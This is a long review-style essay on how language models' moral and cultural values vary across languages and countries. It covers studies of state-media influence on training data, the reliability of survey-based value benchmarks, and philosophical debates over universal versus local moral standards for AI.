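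Translation can also change a question's meaning. "Duty", "honour" and "fairness" have no exact equivalents in many languages, and the words on a rating scale may be stronger in one language than in another. Farid and colleagues checked whether their translations preserved the meaning and concluded that translation was not the main cause of the differences. Wu and Piper found no significant difference between the morals given by people who read a story in its original language and those given by people who read a translation. These checks make translation a less likely explanation for the results of these two studies, but they do not cover studies that asked other questions.

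Training sources also differ between languages. Farid and colleagues traced OLMo 2's answers to 75 English scenarios back to its training text and found that its reasoning most resembled material on psychology, education, policy and law. A language with few websites on these subjects will have a different mix of training text, perhaps with more scripture, news or machine-translated text. The model may then sound more religious in that language because of what people have put online, even if its speakers are no more religious than anyone else.

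These causes are hard to separate for two further reasons. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that models from different countries differ in their training text, the languages they support and the rules they follow, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of language from that of a model's origin. Most experiments also change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) proposes a way to vary them separately, which could show whether a model misreads an Urdu question or reasons differently in Urdu.

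### What a state allows people to publish

Even a model that perfectly absorbed the text in a language would learn only what its speakers had published, and in many countries the state influences what they publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in China in their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 from an official study app, then searched CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles.

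More than 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material. Commercial models were evidently trained on such text too, since they correctly completed distinctive official phrases 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half.

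To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After training on the full 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text still answered that it was.

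The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Few people in Japan think well of China's government, so the model cannot have been moving towards Japanese opinion. The political views carried over to Japanese through the shared script.

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which prompt language had produced each one. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers to the political questions, it rated the one from the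 Chinese prompt more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, so the more capable model had the larger slant. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

Finally, the team compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's media, the more the models' answers in the local language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models trained on. Still, the Llama experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect. Waight and colleagues also replicated the main results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

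The slant can arise from ordinary web data, without anyone at an AI company making a chatbot reluctant to criticise leaders. The study measured attitudes to governments, not moral views in general, but censorship covers moral subjects as well. Russia, for example, bans positive portrayals of same-sex relationships. Text published there will contain few of them, whatever Russians privately think, and a model trained on it could present the law's position as a consensus among Russians. Dissenters lose the most, because the state keeps their views out of print. Censorship may also help to explain why Zewail and colleagues found models more accurate about countries with a freer press.

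### One language, many cultures

The rule that 70% of speakers must live in one country excludes Spanish, Arabic and English, which are each spoken in many countries. The hopeful hypothesis also makes least sense for these languages. In Vicario and colleagues' data, Spanish was the only interview language in 12 countries and territories, including Uruguay, which allows abortion on request in early pregnancy, and Nicaragua, which bans it completely. If the language is the only clue, the model's answers for the two countries come from the same set and cannot reflect this difference.

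Arabic was the only interview language in seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq. Tunisia has banned polygamy since 1956, while Egypt permits it, and Lebanon has large Christian communities with their own family law. Much published Arabic is also in a formal standard language that hardly anyone speaks at home, so a model may have learned more from newspapers and sermons than from how families discuss a divorce.

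English is the hardest case because so many people use it as a second language. It accounted for 86% of the survey interviews in Kenya, 81% in Singapore and 55% in Nigeria. When the model's answers are weighted by interview language, 86% of Kenya's score comes from the same English answers used for Britain, so only the Swahili answers can make the two scores differ. A Nigerian may write to a chatbot in English without having British or American values. She may use it because she went to school in it, because the model works better in it, or because she speaks Igbo and her neighbours speak Hausa.

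## How far can tests of a model's cultural values be trusted?

Most of the findings so far come from giving a model survey questions and measuring how far each option it chooses is from a country's average answer. The researcher then combines these differences into one distance.

An average leaves out how people divided. Suppose 100 people in each of two countries rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, like this:

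| | Answer 1 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Answer 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Country B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.5 |

People in Country A nearly agree, while Country B has two opposed camps. A model that answers 5 is half a point from both averages, although half of Country A gave that answer and nobody in Country B did. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem. If p_k is the share of the model's answers that fall on option k, and q_k is the share of people's answers, one such measure is

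D = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

D is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. A model that always answers 5 has a D of 0.5 for Country A and 1 for Country B.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) builds a benchmark on this principle, using World Values Survey data and several paraphrases of each question. Google's 2022 model PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from the Netherlands, on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. A single score for all topics could easily hide a result like this.

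Models also tend to give middling answers. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Because such answers resemble those of any moderate country, the researchers used a measure that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

### Three assumptions

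In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identified three assumptions behind survey tests. *Stability* means the result reflects the model, not how the researcher asked. *Extrapolability* means agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture. They tested these assumptions on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

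The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied only whether the answer options were reversed and whether the model had to give an option's number or its full text. All five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. Reversing the options could therefore change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

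Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. When a model had to explain its reasoning first, its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks shifted a lot (an effect of 0.77), while its preference about hierarchy barely moved (0.015). Ratings also changed when the model played a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The survey experiment is clearer evidence of instability, because these changes to the prompt are less trivial than reversing a list. Reasoning may improve a judgement, and a coach may have good grounds to look for different things.

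To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question values survey on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only a few dimensions, the new groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, and the match improved as they added dimensions. Real survey data from those countries showed the same pattern. The result is therefore a reason for caution about short questionnaires, whether people or models answer them.

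A model's stated values may also fail to predict its judgements about concrete cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, cites a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 by Nunes and colleagues. Both models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire fairly consistently, but the values they endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their verdicts on concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

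Khan and colleagues tested steerability by telling the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A second prompt, which software had optimised using real survey answers, cut the ratio to 1.94. Even with this prompt, another country's answers were on average a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choice with national averages, which are rarely extreme.

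Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The original test had forced the model to choose. GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that offered that answer. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences come largely from the question format. The neutral answers could also come from training, because developers teach chatbots to treat people equally. A preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose would still matter if someone used the model to rank applications for aid.

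### When new labels reverse a verdict

Changing the labels on two options can reverse a model's apparent moral preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier experiment in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model decides who should die. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

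The model was mostly responding to the labels. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. The scenarios from the earlier study were also unbalanced, because Case 1 spared the larger group about three times as often as Case 2 did. A model biased toward Case 1 would therefore seem to favor saving more lives.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formats. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 only 12.6% of the time. Small changes in format altered its answers in 16% of the cases that set humans against pets, but in 70% of those that differed only in the victims' sex. The 70% figure is less serious than it looks, because inconsistency is a moral fault only when the case gives a reason to prefer one side. A model with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman still has to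 pick one, and it might as well go by the option's label.

### Testing for the right reasons

Haas and colleagues propose tests that show whether a model responds to such reasons. Their co-author May explained to UAB Reporter that evaluators need questions no model has seen, because the standard ones are in the training text. Evaluators should also ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

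One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his own father. The donor would then be the child's genetic father and, within the family, its half-brother. The case sounds like incest, although no relatives have sex. A model that relies on familiar wording might condemn the donation as incest and miss the questions that matter, such as whether everyone consented and what the child will be told.

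Evaluators would then vary the details, changing some that matter morally and some that do not. Suppose a model changes its verdict in 70% of cases when the donor no longer consents, but also in 60% of cases when the donation moves from Monday to Tuesday. The first result is then weak evidence of moral sensitivity, because the model changes its verdict almost as often when the edit is morally irrelevant.

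People from different cultures may disagree about which details matter in a moral question. Many Sunni Muslim scholars forbid donated sperm because they believe it confuses lineage, while a secular ethicist might care mainly about consent and the child's welfare. If one group writes a test's list of relevant details, the test will penalise a model for reasoning that another group finds sound. Haas and colleagues suggest that the field may need a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations of moral competence.

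*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for responses to 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria include identifying a relevant consideration and avoiding harmful advice. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, and another language model checks which ones the tested model's reasoning meets. To check whether the scoring favoured one verdict, the researchers had experts argue for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

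The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to MINT Lab, models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm and 41.5% on those about how moral considerations fit together. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Commercial developers usually release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so those models' scores depend partly on the summaries.

The benchmark itself has a cultural slant. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain and Canada. A separate set of 150 cases tests whether models can reason within five moral theories, all Western, from Aristotle's virtue ethics to David Gauthier's contractarianism. A high score therefore indicates good reasoning by the standards of mostly English-speaking philosophers.

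### Local dilemmas and local disagreement

Other researchers start from one country's disputes. Indonesia's state philosophy, Pancasila, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) turned a year of Indonesian news into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible responses and no correct one. Five Indonesians answered each dilemma. The researchers scored 50 models by the share of respondents who chose the same response as the model. GPT-5.4 was among the best, averaging 0.515.

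The researchers call such scores a substantial misalignment with Indonesian opinion, but the respondents often disagreed with one another. The paper's adjusted scores imply that a model that always picked the most popular response would average only about 0.62. Random guessing would average 0.25. If three of the five respondents choose one response and two choose another, a random pair agrees only 40% of the time. Across the dataset, pairs must have agreed less than half the time, so GPT-5.4 matched the respondents slightly better than they matched one another.

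Similarly, Wu and Piper found that when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the morals of their stories, the results were closer to what people wrote than two people's answers in the same language were to each other. A model can achieve this by always giving an answer near the centre of opinion, so a high score doesn't rule out homogenisation, the pull towards a group's typical answer.

The models did worst on dilemmas about religion and national unity, though only 92 questions concerned religion. The test is also narrow because all the dilemmas came from one news site and GPT-4o selected the articles and wrote the questions, although two native speakers checked the questions and rejected 241. Recent models' scores also depended on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.50 with one prompt and 0.42 with another, but the prompts differed in more than format, since only one told the model to answer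 as an Indonesian guided by Pancasila.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise problems in someone else's answer. Its benchmark, X-Value, has 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and gender equality. Human annotators first classified each issue as consensus, if there is a recognised legal, scientific or ethical norm, or pluralist, if people reasonably differ. A good answer has to uphold the norm on a consensus issue. On a pluralist issue, it has to cover the main perspectives, avoid pushing one side, and respect local law and feeling.

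The accuracy of the 17 models tested varied considerably between languages and subjects. The models were better at judging a whole answer than at finding the sentences that made it unacceptable. Giving them the marking criteria helped somewhat, and larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family did better than smaller ones.

The labels are open to question. Five language models rechecked the answers that annotators had approved, and the annotators reconsidered an answer if at least four of the models objected. No similar check is reported for rejected answers, so the review could only make the benchmark stricter. Any leanings the five models shared may have influenced the final labels. The first step, deciding whether an issue such as gay rights is a matter of consensus or of pluralism, is also contentious because it requires a moral judgement.

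### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Only 13 papers tested steerability, ten tested whether verdicts were reasonable, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

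Their main objection is that most difficult moral questions have no reference answer that everyone must accept. Reasonable people disagree about them, so a researcher who wants one correct answer has to combine their judgements somehow, and different methods give different results. They cite work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who showed that combined judgements can be inconsistent even when every individual's are consistent. Suppose three raters agree that breaking a promise is wrong only if the promise was binding and nothing outweighed it:

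| | Was it binding? | Did nothing outweigh it? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. The "correct" answer therefore depends on whether the researcher counts votes on the conditions or on the conclusion.

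Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect of a model what people in a diverse society expect of one another. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Users or communities should also be able to steer it within those limits. People can cooperate with such a model because they can predict how it will respond to different reasons, even if they would have decided otherwise. But the justifications must be the real basis of the verdicts, and none of the 69 papers tested whether they were.

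The objection is a good reason not to treat a survey average as the right answer about divorce. It does not apply to tests of whether a model knows what Moroccans think about divorce, which is a factual question. Under the proposal, someone must also decide where the acceptable range ends, and people from different cultures will disagree about that.

A model could also stay within the range and still be partial. If reasonable advisers divide evenly over whether an adult daughter should move away from her ailing parents, either answer passes. A model that tells every daughter to go would pass each time, yet it would consistently favour one outlook. The pattern would show only if the model's answers were compared across many cases or with a population's answers.

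### Regional gaps that keep appearing

Defenders of survey tests can point out that the same regional gaps keep appearing. Zewail and colleagues, for example, found them with two questionnaires and in local languages. If models' answers were random, their errors should not fall so regularly on the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

This is a good reply to the idea that survey tests measure only noise. It is weaker as evidence of what causes the gaps, because middling answers can also produce consistent errors. A model that shrinks the differences between countries will consistently overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones. If moral concern is lower in the West, this would produce the overestimates for Western countries and the underestimates for non-Western ones.

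Flattening differences between countries would not by itself explain why the errors were larger outside the West. The model's common estimate would also have to be closer to Western views than to others. Moroccans would get a poor estimate in either case. To correct the flattening, the model needs to learn how countries vary, but if its common estimate is also closer to Western views, that estimate needs to change too.

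Results are more persuasive when different kinds of test agree than when the same kind is repeated. The story experiment used no rating scale, so the order of the options cannot explain why the models' morals varied too little between languages. Large gaps that appear across different methods deserve some trust, but rankings of models or countries based on small differences in one format do not.

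### What a convincing test would need

Suppose a team wants to know how well a model advises Moroccan women about divorce. Survey answers would not be enough. The team would need Moroccans of different ages, incomes and degrees of religious observance to write new cases in the languages they use, and to say which answers are acceptable and why. That group should include women who reject the dominant view. The team would also keep some cases private so that developers could not train on them, as MoReBench does with half of its cases.

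Each case would come in several wordings, including open questions and longer conversations where the important fact comes up in passing. Some versions would change a detail that matters, such as whether the husband is violent, and others would change an irrelevant one. Moroccan counsellors would answer the same cases, and judges would compare their advice with the model's without knowing which was which. A score like the 0.515 on the Indonesian dilemmas is hard to interpret without such a human baseline.

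Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before running a test, so that they cannot pick the format with the most striking result. They also recommend that others try to overturn the findings. Publishing the effect of format next to the effect of country would also help. If a model is 0.20 away from Moroccan opinion and 0.12 from French opinion, but rewording the questions can move either figure by 0.10, then a gap of 0.08 in a single format is weak evidence that the model is closer to French opinion.

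Test results also depend on which model is tested and whether it reasons before answering. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and advises readers to judge them with reasoning switched on. Many tests instead make models answer without reasoning. Supryadi and colleagues, for example, limited each answer to eight tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough to give a letter as the answer but too few to make an argument. A thorough test would run current models with and without reasoning, since a model that gives a Moroccan woman sound advice after reasoning for a minute may still give her bad advice when it answers immediately.

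## Should a model apply one moral standard everywhere or follow local ones?

A test can show how far a model's advice about divorce is from what Moroccans think, but not whether its advice should be closer to their views. Developers have to decide whether to hold a model to one moral standard everywhere, let it follow local norms, or combine the two. The choice matters when a 19-year-old student writes that her parents want her to wear a headscarf at university and she doesn't know whether to agree. It also matters when a man asks for help writing messages that will frighten his adult sister into marrying someone she has refused.

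### Universal standards

A model with a single standard would refuse the brother wherever he lived. His sister has the same stake in choosing her husband in Lahore as in Leeds, and it is hard to see why her protection should depend on where she was born. Universalists usually base the standard on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, allows marriage only with the free and full consent of both spouses.

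Developers can rely on human rights without first proving a moral theory. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that some people support these rights because they consider life sacred, and others because they see the rights as a contract between citizen and state or a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. However, agreement is broadest on negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, and these leave many questions open. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give a model more guidance but have less support.

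Evidence also suggests that some moral rules are very widespread. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory of Morality-as-Cooperation, which Zewail and colleagues later used to check their results on language models. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies around the world and looked for moral judgements of seven behaviours: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

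This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes have nothing in common, but it gives a model little guidance, and even a rule that everyone accepted could be wrong. The researchers recorded whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly, or what happened when two rules conflicted. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. The list includes family loyalty and respect for elders, which the brother could appeal to, but not his sister's freedom to choose a husband. Respect for property was the most widespread rule, with evidence from 54 of the 60 societies, but societies differed over who could own what, and in some, people could own other people.

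Critics of human rights object that the supposedly universal standard is a Western liberal one. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that one people may regard as antisocial what another considers a human right. Varshney (2023) makes a similar complaint about AI in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. Anthropic included the Declaration in an earlier constitution for Claude, and Varshney objects that the communities who would use the model had no chance to debate it.

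Some critics find the Declaration too liberal, but the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin found it too patriarchal. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she argued that its drafters wrote it about men and then added women. She also objected that it protects the privacy and honour of the family, which men have used to justify punishing daughters, and that it treats the state as the main threat, although the men who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers.

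A Western origin does not make a right invalid, and many people outside the West have demanded these rights for themselves. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, cites the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, where activists from poorer countries backed a declaration that states must protect all human rights whatever their cultural systems. But governments do not always fully support the treaties they sign. In her 2001 talk, Okin noted that India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel had expressed reservations about the article of the UN convention on discrimination against women that gives husbands and wives equal rights during marriage and when it ends. The United States had not ratified the convention. So the consensus is weakest on family life, which is what both the student and the brother are asking about.

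### Deference to local norms

The best argument for following local norms is that nobody gave a company in California the authority to decide how Indonesian families should live. Gabriel warns that building AI on a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and that with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Local people also know things that outsiders don't, such as how a broken engagement affects a family's standing in a small town.

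Some defenders of deference go further and appeal to moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture. They often argue that since cultures disagree about morality, no culture can be right for everyone. But doctors once disagreed about whether bloodletting cured fevers, and some of them were wrong. Disagreement can also come from circumstances. Two societies that both believe in caring for the old may disagree about nursing homes because only one has good ones. The argument for relativism needs the further premise that no moral standard exists outside cultures, which is the point in dispute. Disagreement is still a reason for a developer to be less confident.

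Relativism also does not imply tolerance. If what is right for a society is whatever its norms approve, then people whose norms tell them to convert their neighbours by force act rightly when they do so. A relativist can't reply that everyone ought to respect other cultures, because that would be a moral standard for every society. A developer who wants a model to respect all cultures therefore needs at least one principle that holds across them. Gabriel starts from the principle that people are free and equal. This gives a company a reason not to impose its values on Pakistan, and it gives the brother the same reason not to impose his on his sister.

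### Who speaks for a culture?

Deference also requires someone to say what the local norms are. Okin argued in her 1998 article that letting someone define them tends to favour those who already have power. Philosophers such as Will Kymlicka had defended special rights for minority cultures, arguing that people need a secure culture to develop self-respect and make choices. Okin replied that most cultures give men and women different roles, and that many are largely concerned with controlling women. Much of this control happens at home, which defenders of group rights seldom examine. A right that protects the culture may therefore protect men's power within it. She noted that male elites around the world use "But this is our culture" to excuse violations of women's rights.

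Her main example in the 2001 talk was an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the court's interference in their religious law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that overturned the ruling. Indian courts have since interpreted that act more generously to divorced women. Okin's wider point was that unequal divorce rules also affect couples who stay married, because a husband who can leave easily when his wife can't has more say in every decision they make.

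Philosophers use the term "internal minorities" for people who dissent from their group's dominant norms or lose out under them, even when they make up half the group. Okin wrote about legal rights, which a chatbot cannot grant. But a developer who asks only religious leaders which answers are acceptable will build those leaders' position into the model. Averaging survey responses is better, although other respondents can still outvote the women whom a rule affects most.

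Okin's critics thought she had described cultures too crudely. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, welcomed her warning about conflicts within minorities but accused her of treating them as monolithic and using Western liberalism to judge and instruct them. He cited a report that a third of reported crimes against women in Britain resulted from domestic violence. He also pointed out that Asian and Middle Eastern feminists had been fighting patriarchy at home, and questioning Western liberalism, since the 1920s. Sassen (1999), in *Culture Beyond Gender*, added that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the majority, and that reducing this discrimination could reduce the demand for group rights.

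In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denied wanting to eliminate any culture. She wanted governments to hold separate discussions with women, especially young women, before accepting a spokesman's account of a group. This leaves the problem of how to treat the views of women who defend the rules that restrict them. Okin thought that Orthodox Jewish women who believed they had equal dignity with men were "seriously deluded", while another critic, Bhikhu Parekh, found such judgements patronising. A model that dismisses these women's views ignores some of the people Okin wanted governments to consult, but a model that accepts all such views without question may mistake resignation for agreement.

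Anne Phillips, in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, describes the opposite danger, that fear of cultural imperialism makes feminists unable to call any practice oppressive. Both dangers apply to chatbots. Detailed knowledge of the arguments within a culture is probably the best protection. A model that can draw on the case Muslim feminists make for a woman's consent can answer the sister without presenting her with a choice between her religion and her freedom.

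### A minimum with room above it

Many proposals combine a few rules that apply everywhere with local variation in everything else. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, outlines a system with a universal layer, which sets a moral threshold, and a local layer that adds a culture's own norms as long as they stay within it. One can write the idea as

a* = argmax F_c(a), for a in M

Here M is the set of answers that meet the minimum, F_c(a) measures how well an answer fits the norms of culture c, and a* is the answer the model gives. The model chooses only from M, so even strong community approval of threatening a reluctant bride cannot make up for breaking the minimum. The formula becomes pure deference if M is removed and strict universalism if the culture is removed.

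The difficulty is deciding what belongs in M. Gabriel draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people with different religions and philosophies could agree on principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist might all reject torture without accepting one another's reasons.

Rawls was mainly concerned with principles for a single society, and a developer could try to follow each society's own consensus. Gabriel gives three reasons this is not enough. Some societies widely support oppressive practices. Even decent societies conflict because their moral beliefs differ. And advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet's basic design has had effects everywhere despite governments' attempts to control it. He therefore looks for a global consensus and considers human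 rights the most promising candidate. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) narrows the list to basic protections that different traditions largely agree on, while *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats rights as a baseline for communities to build on.

Gabriel doubted that a consensus on AI existed yet. He cited a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that many agreed on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that they disagreed about what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies produced more of the documents than any other source, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. He thought a real consensus would have to include people from these regions, give definite guidance, and keep its support once people saw the results. The last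 condition is hard to meet, since the brother may agree that marriage needs consent until he finds out that a model applies this to his own family.

### Fitting the context

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a shared moral core is worth looking for. Their co-authors include Haas, the lead author of the *Nature* paper on moral competence. The paper follows the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each culture has a thick morality, full of particular customs, that is not built on a thin set of common principles. Members of a culture may feel as strongly about a burial rite as about a rule against theft. Leibo and colleagues argue that people with different moralities can live together even if they never agree on values, because they have norms, courts and other ways to settle conflicts.

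An AI system should do what is appropriate in its setting. A comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that would be offensive from a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues think that a single standard for every setting would produce a model that tries to please everyone and ends up too bland for anyone to like.

Leibo and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their view themselves, under the heading "pathological appropriateness". Slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate, and present norms of helpfulness leave women with more of the unrewarding work in offices. In a later essay, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), they reply to the charge of relativism by comparing society to a quilt. The patches can have any pattern, but the stitching has to hold, and researchers can rigorously study which methods of settling conflict work.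 This answers the charge only in part, because a village where no woman dares to refuse a husband may have very little open conflict. Leibo and colleagues also say that a society must keep the losers of a decision engaged, which is a reason to listen to those women, but they give no rule for when the women's objections should prevail.

Varshney argues that colonial rulers treated their own moral philosophy as rational and universal and dismissed that of the people they ruled. He says AI companies now do the same when they fix a model's values and allow only superficial customisation. His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as avoiding harm and telling the truth, from duties that depend on a person's role and situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). On this view, a soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill in battle, and a doctor may lie to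 spare a patient from shock.

He derives four requirements from this. Developers should be free to adapt a model to their users' values and local regulations. Contextual values should come from the communities that will use the model. Communities should be able to express these values in stories, art and ritual as well as in rules. They should also be able to afford to adapt the model. He cites UlizaLlama as an example of openness. It is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Jacaranda Health trained further on Swahili text for use in East Africa.

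Okin's question also applies here, because somebody has to speak for the community that adapts the model. Varshney acknowledges that critics associate Hindu tradition with caste and patriarchy, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. He replies that Hinduism can be separated from caste, and that worries about models with too few controls are themselves paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is less convincing when the person at risk belongs to the community and is asking for the control. His common duties also look much like a shared minimum, though he rejects the idea that developers should assume any values are universal.

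### The student and the headscarf

People have argued about headscarves for decades without dividing neatly into liberals and traditionalists. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (Okin, 1997), the essay that began the debate, opens with a dispute in France over whether girls of North African descent could wear them at school. Defenders of secular education were on the same side as some feminists and the far right, while much of the left accused them of racism or cultural imperialism. Okin later noted that young Muslim women also disagreed, with some seeing such practices as a positive statement of identity and others as something their families or leaders imposed.

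Deferring to local norms gives the student no clear answer because several apply to her. France banned headscarves in state schools in 2004, and Iran made them compulsory for women in the 1980s. A model that followed each country's law would support opposite kinds of compulsion. If it followed her parents or her friends instead, it would have to decide which of them represented her culture.

Human rights support a woman's freedom to wear a headscarf or not, but even human rights bodies disagree about how far this freedom goes. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face in public. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the same law violated religious freedom. People still have to interpret a universal standard, and they can reach opposite conclusions.

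Much of the answer is still the same under the different positions. The model should not assume that the student is oppressed or devout. It should ask what the headscarf means to her and what would happen if she refused, and it can explain why some Muslim women cover their hair and others don't. The positions differ on how much her parents' wishes should count. A liberal might treat them as advice that an adult is free to reject, while someone from a more family-centred tradition might think she owes her parents a real effort to reach agreement. Models that lean heavily on autonomy, as Russo and colleagues found, will tend to give the liberal answer without identifying it as liberal.

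The limits of the minimum are also unclear here. Nearly everyone would count a threat of violence as coercion. But if her parents say they will stop paying her rent, some people will call that coercion and others will say parents can spend their money as they like.

### The brother's request

The brother's request leaves much less room for disagreement. Human rights rule it out because his sister has not consented. Okin's argument does too, because he would be using the family's authority against a less powerful member. An overlapping consensus would probably also forbid it, because many religious believers have their own reasons to require consent. Islamic tradition, for example, includes reports that Muhammad let women reject marriages their fathers had arranged, although some classical jurists allowed a father to marry off a virgin daughter without her agreement. Gabriel also discusses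 Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Anyone who might turn out to be the sister has a strong reason to forbid forced marriage.

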